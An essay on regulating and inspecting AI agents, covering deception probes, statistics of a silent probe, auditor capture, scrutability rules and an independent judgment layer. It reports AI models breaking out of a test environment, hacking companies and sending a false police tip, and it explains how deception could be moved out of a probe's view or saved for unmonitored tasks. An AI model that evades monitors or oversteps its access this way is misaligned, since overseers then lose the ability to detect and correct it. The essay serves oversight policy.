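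A model's weights need stricter protection than documents, because anyone who steals them can run the model. An agency could avoid making another copy of them by running its inspection software on the developer's computers and taking away only the results. But the inspectors would then have to trust that those computers were running the right model.

To check that the deployed model is the one they examined, an inspector could compare cryptographic hashes of the two weight files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes. Matching hashes show that the files are the same, but not that the servers answering customers have loaded that file. Some chips can sign a statement of what they are running, which shifts part of the trust to the chip's manufacturer. The developer can also change an agent's instructions, tools or memory without changing its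 weights, so the inspector would need a record of those too.

Regulators may find it harder to recruit staff than to obtain legal powers. Krywko reports in *Scientific American* (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He also says that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because they mainly need access to people. But auditors who work beside those people may befriend them and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

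Outside testers can also depend on developers for computing power. OpenAI is supplying the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests. An agency that wanted to run its own probes over millions of tasks would need a large budget or access to the developer's machines.

The tools used for inspection may come from the company being inspected. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, observe that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main check on agents working inside the companies. They propose that evaluators test specific claims, such as that the monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue agent, and are trustworthy.

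Cotra (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify, she writes, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Apollo's lists of claims are a partial answer, since they specify what an evaluator should check but not how much evidence would be enough.

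Cotra also points out good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A probe named in law would be open to the same problem. Suppose a statute required an agent's average deception score to stay below 0.1. A developer could train the model against the probe until it passed, and the easiest way to lower the score might be to move the information about deception to a direction the probe doesn't read. The same thing could happen more slowly, without any intent to cheat, if the developer tried many versions of a model and always released the one with the lowest score.

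A law could forbid training on the official probe, and inspectors could check the training code for violations. The agency could also keep some of its probes and test cases secret. Neither would fully prevent developers from selecting models that happened to score well, but secret tests would make this harder.

### What a silent probe proves

Suppose the developer of a widely used agent tells a regulator that its deception probe watched a million tasks last month and stayed silent.

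The regulator should first ask what "silent" means. Even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 10,000 alarms in a million honest tasks, so complete silence suggests that the probe was not working or that its threshold was very high. A threshold high enough to prevent any false alarms in a million tasks might also miss most deceptions. Alternatively, the probe may have raised alarms that staff reviewed and dismissed.

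If the regulator knows how much the probe covers and catches, it can calculate what the silence rules out. Let N be the number of tasks, c the share that the probe watched, d the share of deceptions in those tasks that would have led to a confirmed alarm, and π the share of all tasks in which the agent deceives someone. The expected number of confirmed alarms is Ncdπ. If there were none, then by the same reasoning as for a clean test record, the regulator can be 95% confident that

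π ≤ 3 / (Ncd)

For a million tasks, this gives:

| Tasks watched | Deceptions caught and confirmed | Highest remaining rate of deception |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 3.3 per million |
| 100% | 45% | 6.7 per million |
| 60% | 30% | 16.7 per million |
| 100% | 1% | 300 per million |
| 100% | 0% | No limit |

The developer's statement is the same in every row. In the second row, the probe catches 90% of deceptions but reviewers recognise only half of them. The last row would apply if the agent's real deceptions left no trace the probe could detect.

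The formula also assumes that deception is as common in unwatched tasks as in watched ones. An agent that can tell when it is unmonitored might deceive people only then. Gaps in coverage can also hide serious incidents even if no agent exploits them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and reported three. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, so even an honest report based on it would have left out a case. Anthropic noticed the gap only while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

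The value of d is the hardest to establish, because it usually comes from deceptions that the developer staged. A regulator could stage its own deceptions without telling the developer which tasks contain them. If the probe caught all 29 in a set of 29 independent cases, the regulator could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of similar cases, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. But real deceptions may look different inside the model from staged ones.

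A model's behaviour may also depend on who appears to be testing it. Krywko reports an August study in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same but changed the user's apparent identity. Models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer mentions that they have recognised the person.

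At best, the regulator can conclude that the agent seldom commits the kinds of deception the regulator planted, in the tasks the probe monitored. That could justify leaving an existing approval in place, but not dropping outside tests or letting the agent do much riskier work. If the developer supplies only its original sentence, the regulator can conclude almost nothing about deception, because d might be close to zero.

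The EU has the legal powers to go further. Under Article 91, the Commission could demand the threshold, the coverage figures and a record of every alarm and its outcome, and under Article 92 its experts could try to plant test cases. California would find this harder. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But the state would need the same figures to show that a statement about a probe was misleading.

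### Keeping models open to scrutiny

Some lawyers would rather stop models from becoming harder to inspect. In *Suspicious Minds*, published by the legal magazine *Lawfare*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems must not gain capability by losing scrutability, people's ability to examine what the systems are doing. They warn that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Their examples from 2026 include the attack on Hugging Face, a Google model that broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies, and Anthropic agents that sent a false tip to a real police department.

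A legislature could apply this principle by making developers show, before each release, that monitors catch misbehaviour in the new model about as often as in the old one. This would require far less than a mechanistic model. It would also turn a promise that OpenAI made voluntarily into a legal requirement. Martino Lena reports that the company released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Without a law, a developer that keeps such a promise could lose business to one that doesn't.

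A rule like this would need a measure of scrutability, and OpenAI describes its own measures as imperfect proxies. Developers could train models to write reasoning that reads well but leaves out what matters, which would satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose. Developers might also have to give up some performance to comply, and the current level of monitoring would count as good enough, although AISI has found signs that it is already weakening. Still, a regulator could measure a drop in scrutability between two versions more easily than decide how much is enough.

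### A judge outside the company

Sawaf (2026), in the philosophy paper *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that the judging should be done outside the company. Sawaf compares governing to refereeing or auditing, which no longer count as such when a party judges itself. Even a perfect internal safety system would not be enough, Sawaf argues, because outsiders could not verify its work. Outside regulation doesn't solve the problem either, because regulators learn only what the provider agrees to report about the system.

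Sawaf proposes a "judgment layer" between the AI system and its users. Every prompt, response and action would pass through it. Someone other than the provider would build and run it, public authorities would write its rules, and outsiders could inspect its decisions. Sawaf compares it to auditors, drug agencies and banking supervisors, which are all independent of the companies they judge.

The proposal would fill a gap, because no current law gives an authority a continuous view of what an agent does. Sawaf says that serious oversight has to reach the model's reasoning, but the layer described in the paper would have the power to block and only black-box access, limited to inputs and outputs. The paper leaves the technical design for deeper access to a later paper. An authority could use the layer to stop an improper payment, but would struggle to explain from it why an invoice agent keeps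 one supplier waiting.

The layer would also depend on the provider more than Sawaf suggests. The provider would have to send all its traffic through it, and an agent working inside the company might have no outside users. The attack on Hugging Face came from such agents. A law could require companies to route internal traffic through the layer too, but someone would have to check that they did.

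An independent layer may also miss the same deceptions as the agent it judges, because it would probably need its own language model to keep up, and models trained on similar text can share blind spots even if different organisations run them. A layer that receives every prompt would also be a valuable target for attackers, and governments could use it for surveillance. Drug agencies show that independence is possible, but they inspect factories at intervals rather than checking each pill before a patient takes it. Sawaf acknowledges that the precedents work more slowly and offers no test of a faster version.

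A regulator could get some of the same independence without a place in the channel. It could write its own test cases, train its own probes and set their thresholds, then run the probes on the developer's machines. The developer would still control the machines, but the regulator would decide what counts as an alarm.
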